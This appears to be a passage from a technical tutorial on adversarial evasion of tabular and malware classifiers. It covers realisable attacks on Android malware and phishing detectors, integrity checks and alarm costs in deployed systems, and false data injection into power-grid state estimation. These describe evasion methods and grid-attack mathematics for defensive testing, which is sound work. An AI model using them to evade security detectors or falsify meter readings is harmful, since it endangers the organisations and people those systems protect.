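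It also helps to test a model on vectors made for other models. On the credit data, a direct attack left a random forest with a robust accuracy of 22.3%. The researchers then tested the same forest on vectors they had built against neural networks, and the most effective set lowered its accuracy to 5.3%. The direct search had missed many feasible vectors that fooled the forest, even though it could query the forest.

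## Turning a feature vector back into a real object

A constrained search produces a feasible vector, which may still be useless to the attacker. In the loan example, an instalment of 300 satisfied the loan equation once the loan amount fell to 9,032, and a lender could grant that loan. But a borrower who needs 9,500 to buy a car gains nothing if the model approves 9,032. They could ask for 9,500 over 60 months, but that application has a different vector, and the model may reject it.

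To show that a vector is realisable, somebody has to make an object with those features and check that it still works and serves its purpose.

### Constraints on the object

Pierazzi and colleagues call the set of possible objects the *problem space*. In their framework, an attack is a sequence of changes T that turns an object z into a new object T(z), and T must satisfy four kinds of constraint.

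*Available transformations* are the changes the attacker can make. A borrower can choose the loan amount and term but can't rewrite their repayment history.

*Preserved semantics* means that the changed object still does what the attacker needs. The framework expresses this as automated tests that must give the same result for the original object z and the changed object T(z). For a program, a test might run both versions and compare what they do.

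*Plausibility* means that the object looks genuine to a person who inspects it. A loan officer may reject an application that lists random letters as the borrower's employer, even if it gets past the model.

*Robustness to preprocessing* means that the attack survives any processing of the object before it reaches the model. Compression can erase small changes to a photograph, and program analysis can strip out code that never runs. The framework requires A(T(z)) = T(z) for every preprocessing step A, so preprocessing must not change the object at all. This is stricter than an attacker needs, because a photograph that compression alters slightly may still fool the classifier. The constraint is still useful to defenders, because they can stop an attack that fails it with a simple clean-up step. Pierazzi and colleagues mention an attack on software that identifies programmers by their style.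 Its designers deliberately ignored the choice between tabs and spaces, which is trivial to change.

In the framework, Γ denotes all four kinds of constraints together. The feature rules Ω follow from Γ, but Γ also contains constraints that the features don't capture. For instance, if a detector doesn't measure program size, no rule in Ω can stop an attack from making the program suspiciously large.

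### Side-effect features

Changing an object to alter one feature often alters others. Pierazzi and colleagues use the term *side-effect features* for the extra features that change because the object has to stay valid.

Suppose a linear detector for phone apps adds up a weight for each component it finds, and flags every app that scores above zero. One app scores 1.2. The attacker plans to add a map, which has a weight of −1.5 and would bring the score down to −0.3. But the map works only if the app can also read the phone's location and download images, and these two features have weights of +0.4 and +0.1. With δ for the intended change, η for the side effects and w for the weights, the score becomes

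$$h(x+\delta+\eta) = h(x) + w\cdot\delta + w\cdot\eta = 1.2 - 1.5 + 0.5 = 0.2$$

and the detector still flags the app.

A different app might also score 1.2 but have access to the phone's location before the change. Its score already includes the 0.4 for location access, so adding the map has a side effect of only +0.1. The score falls to −0.2, and the app evades the detector, although the same addition fails in the first app.

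The instalment in the loan example also changes as a by-product, but a formula gives its new value. Software usually has no such formula, so the attacker has to build the object and extract its features to see the side effects. These can also help the attacker, because they are unrelated to the gradient and may push the score either way. An attacker who wants a safety margin can plan a larger change. If side effects add 0.5 to the score, the intended change in the example has to lower it by more than 1.7.

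### When an attack on the object must exist

Pierazzi and colleagues prove two results that connect attacks on vectors with attacks on objects. The first is a necessary condition. An attack on the object can exist only if some feasible vector fools the model:

$$\exists\,\delta:\quad x+\delta \in X_\Omega \quad\text{and}\quad h(x+\delta) < 0$$

The proof starts with a changed object that evades the detector. The detector misclassifies this object's feature vector, which satisfies every true rule because the object is valid. The difference between this vector and x is the δ in the condition.

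If a defender proves that no feasible vector fools the model, then no real object does either, however the attacker searches for one. This holds only if the written constraints allow every vector a real object can produce. For example, a solver might prove that no feasible loan application fools the model when loans run for 36 or 60 months. If the lender then introduces 48-month loans, the proof doesn't cover them, and one may fool the model. The same problem arises if the constraints treat a web domain's age as fixed and the attacker buys an old domain.

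A distance limit is also a constraint. Zaro's proof for the random forest covered only changes within ε = 0.2, but an attacker may be able to change the traffic by more than that. Mined rules are even less suitable for such a proof because they reject some genuine records, and an attacker could use vectors like those of the rejected records.

Rules that are too loose don't undermine the proof. An impossible vector that passes them may raise a false alarm, but it can't hide a real attack. For the proof to hold, the constraint set has to be complete, meaning that it admits every vector a real object can produce. Soundness matters only because an unsound set makes the proof harder to obtain.

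The other result is a sufficient condition. An attack on the object exists if some feasible vector fools the model and the attacker can also produce every feasible vector:

$$\forall\,\delta \text{ with } x+\delta \in X_\Omega,\quad \exists\,T:\quad T(z) \text{ satisfies } \Gamma \quad\text{and}\quad \varphi(T(z)) = x+\delta$$

Someone who submits an image file and can set each pixel meets this condition. The attacker with the map doesn't, unless the rules forbid a map without its two companions. The condition is also stricter than necessary, since an attacker needs only one vector that fools the model and that they can build. Pierazzi and colleagues add that if the condition holds for only some features, the attacker can limit the search to those.

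Most practical cases lie between the two conditions, in that some feasible vector fools the model but the attacker can't build every feasible vector. The attacker then has two main ways to look for an object. One is to start from a promising vector and look for edits that bring the object's features close to it. The other is to edit the object more or less at random and keep the edits that lower the score, which requires no target vector.

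### The Android study

To test the framework, Pierazzi and colleagues collected about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, roughly a tenth of them malicious. They trained two detectors on two thirds of the apps. DREBIN is a linear model whose features record which components an app contains, such as permissions and web addresses. Sec-SVM is a variant that spreads the weight more evenly across features, so an attacker has to change more of them. The attacker had full knowledge of each detector and changed apps only by adding material from benign ones.

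The researchers attacked only the malicious apps that a detector had caught, 5,330 for DREBIN and 4,108 for Sec-SVM. Every modified app that their software managed to build evaded the detector, and modifying one usually took less than 100 seconds.

This 100% success rate excludes the apps on which the software crashed. The software ran to completion on 89.5% of the apps in the easiest setting, where the attack had to evade DREBIN by a small margin, and on 73.3% in the hardest, where it had to evade Sec-SVM by a wide one. Pierazzi and colleagues attribute the crashes to bugs in a research tool, and they are probably right that a better tool would crash less. But if all the attacked apps are counted, the success rate is between 73% and 90%.

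Sec-SVM forced the attack to change more features than DREBIN did. But the finished apps were similar to those built against DREBIN on measures such as size, and most were within the normal range for benign apps. The number of changed features was therefore a poor measure of how much harder the attack had become.

In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) reran the published attack on 100 malicious apps. The original code built four modified apps against DREBIN and none against Sec-SVM, because two parts of the software were incompatible. After the researchers fixed this, the attack always evaded both detectors, but it changed more features than predicted. The predicted averages were 5.0 features against DREBIN and 13.3 against Sec-SVM, while the finished apps differed from the originals in 20.7 and 26.6. The predictions included the side effects of the material chosen for insertion,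 but not of everything else that came with it. The extra changes didn't prevent evasion, perhaps because most of them also came from benign apps.

### Testing whether the object still works

Pierazzi and colleagues designed their changes so the added material would not affect how an app runs. They also installed and ran each modified app on an emulator, a program that imitates a phone. They describe this as a smoke test, a quick check that nothing is obviously broken.

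Scano and colleagues used a stricter test. They installed the original app on a spare phone and had a program work through its screens and buttons for four minutes. They then reset the phone and did the same with the modified app. During both runs they recorded errors and calls to the operating system's security-relevant functions, such as those for storage and networking. The modified app passed if it ran without a fatal error, none of the added calls ran, and it used every monitored function that the original had used.

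The results for five attacks or attack versions depend heavily on which test you accept. AdvDroidZero is another published attack, and DroidBreaker is the researchers' own.

| Attack | Builds and installs | Runs without errors | Behaves like the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 attack, original code | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 2020 attack, first fix | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| 2020 attack, both fixes | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
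| AdvDroidZero | 66 of 100 | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| DroidBreaker | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

(For the version with both fixes, the running text of the paper gives 38 passes where its results table gives 32.)

After the first fix, all 100 apps installed, but none of the 50 tested would run. A study that only checked installation would have counted all 100 as working attacks. The apps from the original study may still have worked, since Pierazzi and colleagues did run theirs. The re-run used a physical phone with Android 11, and an older emulated system may have accepted files that this phone rejected. With both fixes in place, about two thirds of the tested apps behaved like the originals, so the main claim that software can produce real, working apps that evade these detectors in bulk still holds, though at a lower rate.

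Scano and colleagues also correct each attack's success rate by multiplying it by the share of apps that still work. AdvDroidZero's best result against DREBIN falls from 84% to just under 50%. This correction is accurate only if apps that evade the detector are as likely to work as the rest. An app with more changes may be more likely to evade the detector and more likely to break, so it's safer to count the apps that evade it and still work.

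Even the stricter test can pass a broken app. Malware that is waiting for a certain date, or for instructions from an operator who can't reach an isolated phone, may do nothing during the four-minute test. If both versions sit idle, their records match and the modified one passes. Some malware also stays idle on purpose when it recognises an emulator, which is one reason the researchers used a real phone. As they describe it, the test compares which functions the app calls, so a modified app that calls the same functions with the wrong data would pass.

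The test can also fail an app for reasons unrelated to the attack. Four of the DroidBreaker apps failed. Two of them broke even when the researchers only unpacked and repacked the originals, and in the other two, the monitoring tool missed some parts of the app. A tester can catch most such cases by comparing the original app's first run with a second run and with a run of a repacked but otherwise unchanged copy, because any differences between these runs come from the test.

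Finally, an attacker doesn't always need identical behaviour. A borrower who first asked for 10,000 may accept 9,500. Some of the 18 apps that behaved differently after both fixes may still have been good enough for an attacker to use, but an automated comparison can't show whether they were.

### Eleven phishing pages

Ben-Tov and colleagues tested CaFA, their constrained attack on tabular models, on 11 real phishing pages from PhishTank, a public archive of reported phishing sites. Their neural network had detected all 11. For each page, they extracted the feature vector, ran an attack on it, and tried to change the page's code and web address by hand to match the result. They recorded whether the changes could be made and whether the rebuilt page evaded the network. They did this for several attacks and for versions of CaFA with some steps switched off.

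With the best version, they rebuilt about 55% of the 11 pages, or 6, so that the pages evaded the network. The Wilson interval runs from 28% to 79%, so the study shows that such pages exist but gives only a rough idea of how common they are.

The comparison between versions is more informative, though it uses the same few pages. Ordinary PGD did much worse than CaFA. Just requiring each feature to have a possible value, such as a whole number of characters in a web address, made some of the recipes usable. Changing fewer features helped further. A recipe that alters only the links on a page is much easier to follow than one that alters several parts of the code that depend on each other.

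Adding the mined denial constraints brought no further improvement over changing fewer features. The mined set missed some relations between shares of links, so a vector could satisfy every constraint and still describe an impossible page, such as one where 100% of the links are empty but 20% lead to other sites. Enforcing the mined constraints had raised CaFA's feasible success rate on the phishing test data. But that rate only measures how often vectors fool the model and satisfy the mined constraints, and a vector can do both without being easier to turn into a real page.

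The limit on how far each feature could move also saved work. It kept changes to the web address to a few characters, while a drastic change might have meant buying a new domain. Ben-Tov and colleagues report that the rebuilt pages looked identical to the originals, and take this as a sign that they still worked. That is reasonable evidence for a page meant to deceive visitors, but a page can look right and still have a broken form. The researchers also did the rebuilding and the judging themselves, and a more skilled web developer might have rebuilt some of the pages they gave up on.

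### How real attackers work

All these experiments start from a model that the researchers can inspect. In the position paper *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), a group from academia and industry, question whether real attackers do anything similar. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient computations.

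Apruzzese and colleagues then obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing pages. In July 2022 alone, the company's detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing samples, which experts had to sort by hand. The great majority were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest and found tricks that attackers have used for decades. The website for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* has screenshots of 100 evasive pages.

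In a 2021 contest, participants had to get phishing pages past a detector they couldn't inspect, using as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team was the first to submit a solution, and the winning team was the last. Researchers usually measure the effort behind an attack by counting queries, which leaves out the time people spend thinking.

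For network intrusion detection, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients. It adds that outsiders can't see a deployed model's gradients, that these systems aren't built to answer outsiders' queries, and that the strong dependencies between features make gradient attacks even less practical. The points about gradient access and queries are convincing, but the one about dependencies is weaker because an attacker can handle them without gradients, as MoEvA2 did on the botnet data using only the model's score.

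The evidence about real attackers also has gaps. The company's sample contained only pages the detector was uncertain about, so the experts would never have seen a page that it confidently mislabeled as benign. An incident database contains only what somebody noticed and reported, and a finished phishing page doesn't show whether its maker used gradients or guesswork. Apruzzese and colleagues conceded at the end of their conference talk that they could not yet prove the claim in their title.

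Even if the claim is true, tests on feature vectors would still be useful, because the necessary condition holds for every attacker. Somebody who evades a detector by guessing has also produced a feasible vector that the model misclassifies, and a tester who uses gradients can find such vectors without making all the guesses. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) makes a similar argument in response to Apruzzese and colleagues. It assumes that an attacker without gradients would follow much the same strategy as its own attack, but would try changes at random instead of using the gradient to pick the important ones. The paper doesn't test that assumption, and an attacker who relies on old techniques may never try the changes that a gradient would suggest.

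Building real objects is also slow. Bostani and colleagues point out that building real Android apps takes too long to be practical for adversarial training, which needs many attacked examples. A tester faces a milder form of the same problem. Testers can search thousands of vectors quickly and use the results to decide which features to look at. In the phishing study, the researchers used the vectors as instructions for rebuilding pages, and only had to rebuild those they had found through the search.

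Such a search would probably have missed most of the uncertain pages from July 2022, though, because it starts from known phishing records and stays within a certain distance of them, and those pages resembled nothing in the training data. A tester can cover some of this gap by collecting inputs that the deployed detector scores as uncertain and looking at what their makers did. A real attacker will usually choose the working method that takes the least money and effort, so changes that need little of either deserve attention first. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

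An object that fools the model may still fail against the rest of the system. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as a stack of layers that mix machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block attacks at scale, including attempts to learn about the system by sending it many queries. Deep learning is most effective in the last layer, which few events reach. The verdict combines several layers and arrives with a delay, so a spammer can't easily tell which change affected it. By contrast, 78 of the 88 papers covered only deep learning.

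## Placing integrity checks in a deployed system

An *integrity check* is a test in a running system that rejects or flags inputs whose parts are malformed or inconsistent with each other. Sheatsley and colleagues suggested discarding records that break the rules of their domain because they consider such records "manifestly adversarial". How useful this would be depends on who supplies the features and how many legitimate records also break the rules.

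### Who supplies the features

The traffic detector described earlier computes all three of its features from the same packets, so the total bytes equal the number of connections times the average, whatever traffic an attacker sends. Simonetto and colleagues assume more generally that any vector generated from a real object satisfies all the constraints by construction. An attacker who has found the vector (10, 500, 3,000) can't submit it, because the detector accepts only packets. A check on the equation for total bytes would therefore never reject an attack. It could still reveal a bug in the feature code, which is a good reason to include it in the software's tests.

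Card-fraud detection often works the same way. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Data with Attack Propagation* (Melo, 2023) describes systems in which attackers can change some raw fields directly, and the system then computes aggregates over time and over entities. Suppose a thief splits a $900 purchase into three of $300. The system recalculates the day's payment count and average, which still multiply to $900. A check that the count times the average equals the total would therefore accept the thief's payments as well as those of honest customers.

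Only relations that the computation itself creates are safe in this way. An object can also contain the same fact twice, as an internet packet does with its actual length and the length field in its header. If a detector takes one feature from each, a single malformed packet can make the two features contradict each other.

Checks can block attacks where a value that depends on others arrives from outside the system. A loan form may calculate the instalment in the applicant's browser and send it with the amount and the term, and the applicant can edit all three first. A broker may send a lender both a customer's total debt and the separate debts. A phone app may report its own measurements. Many companies keep computed features in a shared database, called a *feature store*, and anyone with permission to write to it can change one column without changing the others. Some models also accept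 feature vectors directly, so a caller can submit exactly what PGD produces.

With such an interface, even an unconstrained attack is a threat, and a check on the domain constraints blocks most of its output. But the attacker can switch to a search that obeys the constraints, like the one that fooled the credit model on 97% of requests. Removing the redundant value is often better. If the lender ignores the submitted instalment and calculates its own, a false one has no effect. Similarly, an interface can accept the original object and compute the features itself.

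### The checks in order

Suppose a broker sends a lender a file with the loan from the earlier example: 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months, with an instalment of 332.14. The file may pass through up to seven checks before the lender acts on the model's answer.

A *checksum* is a short number that the sender calculates from the file and attaches to it. The lender repeats the calculation and compares the results. A toy recipe is to add the loan amount, the term and the instalment in cents, and keep the last two digits. The sum is 10,000 + 36 + 33,214 = 43,250, so the checksum is 50. If a transmission error changes the instalment to 300.00, the sum becomes 40,036, and the lender notices that 36 doesn't match 50. But the recipe is public, so somebody who changes the instalment on purpose can also change the checksum to 36.

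A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 makes it practically impossible to find a different file with the same hash, but anyone can still alter the file, calculate its new hash and attach that instead. A hash protects against tampering only if the lender receives it by a route that the attacker can't alter.

The broker calculates a *digital signature* from the file with a secret private key, and the lender verifies it with the matching public key. Someone who changes the instalment without that private key can't produce a valid signature for the new file. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards, requires this kind of protection for the system that translates internet names into addresses. The server has to supply proof of the data's origin and integrity, such as a signature, and the client has to verify it, because a signature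 only blocks altered data if the recipient checks it.

The same method can protect a feature store. The feature code signs each row it writes, and the model rejects rows without a valid signature. But a signature shows only who sent the data, so a dishonest broker can sign a false application. An attacker can also resend an old signed file unless the signed content includes a date or serial number that the lender checks.

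*Format parsing* turns the file into named values and rejects it if, for example, a field is missing or the amount contains letters. It should come after the signature check, because malformed files can exploit bugs in the parser. A parser can also accept ambiguous files. If a file contains two income fields, one program may read the first and another the last. The lender can avoid this by rejecting duplicate fields and parsing the file only once.

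*Schema and range tests* compare each value with its permitted type and limits. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SI-10*, which reproduces NIST's text on input validation, gives the example of a field that accepts only numbers from 1 to 100, so "387", "abc" and "%K%" are invalid. These tests would reject a loan term of 387 months, but an instalment of 300 would pass because it is a normal value.

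Some validation tools examine whole datasets. According to TensorFlow's documentation, TensorFlow Data Validation, part of a widely used machine-learning toolkit, compares summary statistics with a schema and looks for differences between the training data and the live data. Such tools are common in industry. *Data validation for machine learning* (2019), a summary of research at Google, describes a system that checks several petabytes a day across more than 700 pipelines there. These tools are well suited to finding a bug that affects many records. But an attacker may need to change only one record, and one instalment of 300 hardly changes the statistics of a million loans.

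*Recomputing derived fields* catches that instalment, because the loan equation gives 332.14, but it accepts any input whose fields agree with each other. A borrower who doubles their income in both the monthly and yearly fields passes, and so does the smaller loan of 9,032 with its instalment of 300.

*Comparison with an independent source* can catch the inflated income, for example if the lender obtains payroll records. In the domain data, a lookup in the registry would expose a false registration date, but an attacker who buys an old domain would pass. The source has to be one that the attacker doesn't control, so a second report from the same broker doesn't count. (Sensor readings can also be compared with physical laws or with the output of a trained detector.)

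*Human review* can catch problems that nobody wrote a rule for, such as an employer's name made of random letters. It is slow, so people usually review only a selection of inputs, such as those a detector marks as uncertain. NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning describes a commercial phishing detector, studied by Apruzzese and colleagues, that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Of these, 100 were adversarial, so an analyst would review 46 samples for each adversarial one. Attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring images. A page with a blurred logo is still a valid page, so it would pass the earlier checks.

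### What the official guidance covers

NIST's taxonomy lists three kinds of defence against evasion that have held up: adversarial training, formal verification and randomised smoothing, which evaluates the model's predictions under random noise. It does not include input checks among them, and it says that detecting adversarial examples is as difficult as defending against them.

An exact check is still useful despite that warning. Recomputing an instalment reliably exposes a false one, but this is a much narrower task than detecting every adversarial example, many of which satisfy all the rules. An integrity check limits the attacker to consistent inputs, and the model still has to classify those correctly.

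NIST's catalogue of safeguards is more relevant to input checks. It recommends restricting inputs to trusted sources and approved formats, and verifying that the system responds to invalid inputs in a predictable and documented way. In a draft outline for predictive AI, NIST (2026) proposes applying both, along with controls on data integrity and provenance. One of the outline's two use cases is a model that screens résumés from the public.

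The outline only lists these safeguards for possible inclusion and doesn't yet explain how to adapt them to a predictive model. NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, was last updated in October 2026 and still offers the January outline. Anyone building such a system now has to work out the rules for their own features.

### Most alarms are false

The mined rules with the best F1 score on the bank data had a completeness of 88.3%. Suppose a system applies them to a million honest inputs and 100 attacks. They reject 11.7% of the honest inputs, or 117,000. In the tests by Ben-Tov and colleagues, these rules caught about 75% of deliberate violations, so suppose they catch 75 of the attacks. The share of alarms that are attacks is then

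$$\frac{75}{117{,}000+75} \approx 0.064\%$$

or about one in 1,560. At two minutes per alarm, reviewing them all would take 3,900 hours. A record that breaks these rules is therefore far from "manifestly adversarial".

The other mined sets do little better. The small set of 100 rules would raise about 9,000 false alarms and catch seven attacks, or about one attack per 1,300 alarms. The largest set would catch all 100 attacks but reject 856,000 honest inputs, or about one attack per 8,600 alarms.

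In general, let π be the share of inputs that are attacks, s the share of attacks that the check catches and c its completeness. The share of alarms that are attacks is

$$p = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi)(1-c)}$$

When attacks are rare, the share of alarms that are attacks depends mostly on the number of false alarms. For that share to reach half in this example, the check could reject only 75 of the million honest inputs, which requires a completeness of 99.9925%.

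Testing a rule for such a low error rate takes a lot of data. If 1,500 genuine records all pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.2%, or 2,000 false alarms per million. This uses the standard 95% limit, which is about 3/n when n records produce no failures. Showing that the rate is below 0.0075% takes about 40,000 records without a failure. The easiest way to collect them is to run a new rule on live inputs and log its results without blocking anything. The few attacks among these inputs will hardly affect the count.

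The 75% figure is also too high, because an attacker who knows the rules can search for vectors that satisfy them. The check then catches almost nothing but still raises false alarms.

### When to reject, correct, flag or log

The right response to an alarm depends on p and three costs. Let D be the loss from an attack that gets through, H the cost of rejecting an honest input, and r the cost of a human review. For simplicity, assume that logging is free, that reviewers are always right, and that the model would approve every input in question.

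| Response | Average cost per alarm |
|---|---|
| Log it and let the input through | pD |
| Flag it for review | r |
| Reject the input | (1 − p)H |

Review is cheaper than logging if p, the fraction of alarms that are attacks, is above r/D, and cheaper than rejection if p is below 1 − r/H. Suppose a fraudulent loan costs the lender D = $10,000, a wrongly rejected customer costs H = $200 and a review costs r = $10. It is then cheapest to log alarms without acting on them when fewer than 0.1% are attacks, review them when between 0.1% and 95% are, and reject the inputs when more than 95% are.

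With p at 0.064%, the mined rules fall into the first group. Reviewing all their alarms would cost about $1.17 million but prevent only $750,000 in losses. An exact check, such as recomputing the instalment, may do much better. If it wrongly rejected ten honest applications in a million and caught 30 attacks, 75% of its alarms would be attacks, and each alarm would be worth reviewing. It is therefore best to calculate p separately for each rule, because false alarms from a few bad rules can far outnumber the alarms from a good one.

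Rejection makes sense at a much lower p if an honest sender can easily try again. Suppose a failed checksum makes the broker's computer resend the file automatically, at a cost of ten cents. Rejection then costs less than review at any p, and less than logging if more than about one alarm in 100,000 is an attack. The lender should reject the file even though nearly every failed checksum is an accident.

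Correction is the best response if the system can calculate the right value from data it trusts. Replacing an instalment of 300 with 332.14 does not harm an honest applicant, and the model then scores a consistent record. The log should keep the submitted value, because someone who repeatedly sends false instalments may be testing the system. Correction is risky if the check cannot identify which value is wrong. For example, when a customer's total debt is lower than the sum of their separate debts, the total may be out of date, or one of the separate debts may be too high.

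The calculation also shows that an alarm needs no review if the model declines the application, because the attack has then failed and a review wouldn't prevent any loss.

Anyone who sees a rejection learns something about the rules. In its catalogue, NIST advises writing error messages that help people correct a mistake without revealing information that others could exploit. Telling an applicant that the instalment doesn't match the loan reveals nothing new, since the loan equation is public, but naming the mined rule that an application broke would help an attacker get around it.

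### A bank's overdraft system

*Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2020) studies a system that the bank BGL BNP Paribas in Luxembourg uses to decide on overdrafts. When a payment exceeds a customer's balance, the system collects information from about a dozen sources, turns it into 46 features and gives them to a random forest. The system had handled more than 400,000 requests in 30 months.

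The researchers attacked the model with three methods that ignore the domain constraints. These methods succeeded 17% to 80% of the time, but none of the resulting vectors satisfied the constraints. The researchers then built CoEvA2, an evolutionary search that includes the constraints and also tries to maximise the overdraft. CoEvA2 started from 4,000 requests that the model had correctly rejected and succeeded on 8.45% of them. It produced more than 13,000 vectors that satisfied the constraints and got an overdraft of over 1,000 currency units approved.

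A live check of the same constraints would have stopped every vector from the first three attacks and none of the 13,000. The researchers used the constraints to generate and evaluate attacks, and the paper describes no live check.

The bank always rejected overdrafts above a fixed limit. CoEvA2 typically raised the amount to that limit within 200 generations. The limit capped the loss on each request, though it didn't prevent the attack, and it would also cap the loss from attacks that nobody had anticipated.

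Human review could not stop this kind of attack because the system approves requests automatically and sends only the rejected ones to an employee, who can overrule it. This saves work, but an attacker wants an approval, so a successful attack never reaches the employee. The bank would find out later, when the customer failed to repay. The bank could also send the employee any approval that fails an integrity check and a random sample of all approvals.

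Whether such checks would find anything depends on the attacker's access. The bank controls 30 of the 46 features, including aggregates over time. A customer who can only request payments can't make the bank's own records contradict each other. Someone who can write to one of the dozen sources might, and comparing it with the other sources could expose the change. Ghamizi and colleagues give the debt ratio, monthly repayments divided by monthly income, as an example of a dependent feature. A confidentiality agreement prevented them from naming the bank's real features. If another department supplies that ratio, the scoring system can recompute it as a check.

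The researchers also retrained the model on successful attacks and ran the new version alongside the old one. They suggest that a request the old model approves and the new one rejects is probably an attack. Whether this is true depends on how often the models disagree about honest requests, which the paper doesn't report. If the old model approved and the new one rejected just 1% of the 400,000 requests, they would raise 4,000 alarms, and more than 2,000 would have to be attacks for the suggestion to be true.

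### Testing with broken records

When a log shows no violations, the check could be working or switched off. To find out, a tester can take a genuine record that passes every check, change it so that it violates one rule, and see which check flags it. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested their mined rules in a similar way.

Each broken record has to be valid in every respect that the earlier checks cover, because otherwise it never reaches the check under test. For the broker's file, this means that the tester needs a signing key that the test system accepts:

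| Change to the valid file | Check that should respond |
|---|---|
| Alter one digit and keep the old checksum | Checksum |
| Alter one digit, update the checksum, keep the old signature | Signature |
| Add a second income field and sign the file again | Format parsing |
| Set the term to 387 months and sign again | Range test |
| Lower the instalment to 300 and sign again | Recomputation |
| Double the income in every field that gives it and sign again | Independent source |

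The unaltered file has to pass, since a system that rejects everything would also catch all six. The tests also need to include small errors, because an instalment of 300 would fail even if somebody had set the tolerance to 30 dollars. The example loan needs a tolerance of about three cents, so an instalment of 332.16 should pass and one of 332.20 should fail.

Some faults lie between the checks, and records like these can reveal them as well.

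**The model reads different data from the check.** A check may examine the broker's file while the model reads a copy in the feature store that someone has since changed. The check and the model may also use separate parsers, which can interpret the same file differently. A tester can look for these problems by changing a stored row after it passes the check and by sending a file with two different income fields. The system can also hash the vector at the check and again when the model scores it, then compare the two hashes. If an attacker could alter the recorded hash too, the system needs to use a signature instead. The simplest protection is to run the last check immediately before the model, on the same copy of the vector.

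New feature code may add columns that no rule covers. A tester can find them by setting each column in turn to an impossible value and listing those that trigger no check. Developers can also prevent the system from starting if the rules and the feature code have different version numbers. When a validation tool reports an anomaly, developers can either fix the data or update the schema (TensorFlow, 2018). Updating the schema is right if, for example, a lender has introduced 48-month loans, but developers may also do it just to silence an alarm quickly. Somebody should therefore confirm the cause before widening a rule, and rerun all the broken records afterwards.

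**The system silently repairs bad values.** Many models can't handle missing values, so software fills in defaults, and *Deequ Data Quality Validation for Machine Learning Pipelines* warns that these can change predictions unexpectedly. If the default for a missing debt is zero, a borrower can look debt-free by leaving the field empty. Reducing a value of 387 to a permitted maximum of 100 also hides the fact that the original was invalid. An operator can test for silent repair by sending one record with the debt missing and another with a value out of range. The system should either reject each record or pass it on with a visible mark, and log it in both cases. If it returns an ordinary score and logs nothing, it is repairing values silently.

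**Some routes to the model may skip the checks.** The web form may have every check while the nightly batch upload, a queue that retries failed requests, or an interface left over from development has none. A tester should send the same broken records through every route. Staff may also need to override a check in an emergency. NIST's catalogue allows this for selected inputs, but only by authorised people and with a record of each use, so the tester should also try to override a check without authorisation.

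A check can also fail while the rest of the system keeps running. If the service that verifies signatures doesn't respond within a second, some systems will score the file anyway, so an attacker can bypass the check by overloading the service. Under NIST's catalogue, systems should fail into a state the organisation has chosen in advance. For large loans, the system might hold applications until the service recovers. The organisation can test this by switching the service off, sending a file with an invalid signature, and seeing whether the model returns a score.

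## Checking sensor readings against each other

Control centres for power grids have long compared meter readings with each other to find faulty ones. Here the readings are the features, and an attacker who takes over some of the meters can change only the readings from those meters. The mathematics is simple enough to work out exactly which false readings this comparison can catch.

### The residual test

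Operators want to know the *state* of the grid, a list x of n numbers such as the voltage angle at each junction. They estimate it from m meter readings z, where m is at least n. In a common linear approximation called the DC model,

$$z = Hx + e$$

where e contains the meters' errors. The matrix H has one row per meter, which gives how strongly that meter responds to each state variable. H depends on the layout of the grid and the electrical properties of its lines.

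With more readings than unknowns, usually no state fits all the readings exactly. The control centre therefore picks the state x̂ whose predicted readings are closest to the actual ones, in the sense of least squares, and gives more weight to accurate meters:

$$\hat{x} = (H^{T}WH)^{-1}H^{T}Wz$$

W is a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are 1 divided by the variance of each meter's error. The *residual*, z − Hx̂, is the difference between the actual and predicted readings. The test flags the data as bad if the residual's length exceeds a threshold τ.

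Suppose three equally accurate meters measure one unknown, x, with H = (1, 1, 2), so the first two meters show x and the third shows 2x. The estimate of x is (z₁ + z₂ + 2z₃)/6. If x is 10 and the meters make no errors, they read (10, 10, 20). If an attacker changes only the third reading, to 26, the estimate becomes (10 + 10 + 52)/6 = 12, for which the meters should read (12, 12, 24). The residual is (−2, −2, 2), with a length of √12 ≈ 3.46, so a check with a threshold of 1 rejects the readings.

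The threshold determines the rate of false alarms. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the squared length of the residual divided by σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with m − n degrees of freedom. Here m − n = 2, and the chance that honest readings exceed the threshold is

$$\alpha = e^{-\tau^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

With σ = 0.27, a threshold of 1 gives about one false alarm in 1,000 tests, but it misses small false changes. If the other two readings are exact, an attacker can raise the third by about 1.7, moving the estimate by 0.58, before the residual reaches 1.

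### Errors that leave the residual unchanged

An attacker who controls all three meters can report (12, 12, 24). This gives the same wrong estimate, 12, but the residual is now zero.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved the general result. Suppose the attacker adds Hc to the readings, where c is any list of n numbers. The new estimate is

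$$(H^{T}WH)^{-1}H^{T}W(z+Hc) = \hat{x}+c$$

and the new residual is

$$z + Hc - H(\hat{x}+c) = z - H\hat{x}$$

The attack doesn't change the residual, so readings that passed the test before still pass, whatever the threshold. The estimate is wrong by c. In the example, c is 2 and Hc is (2, 2, 4).

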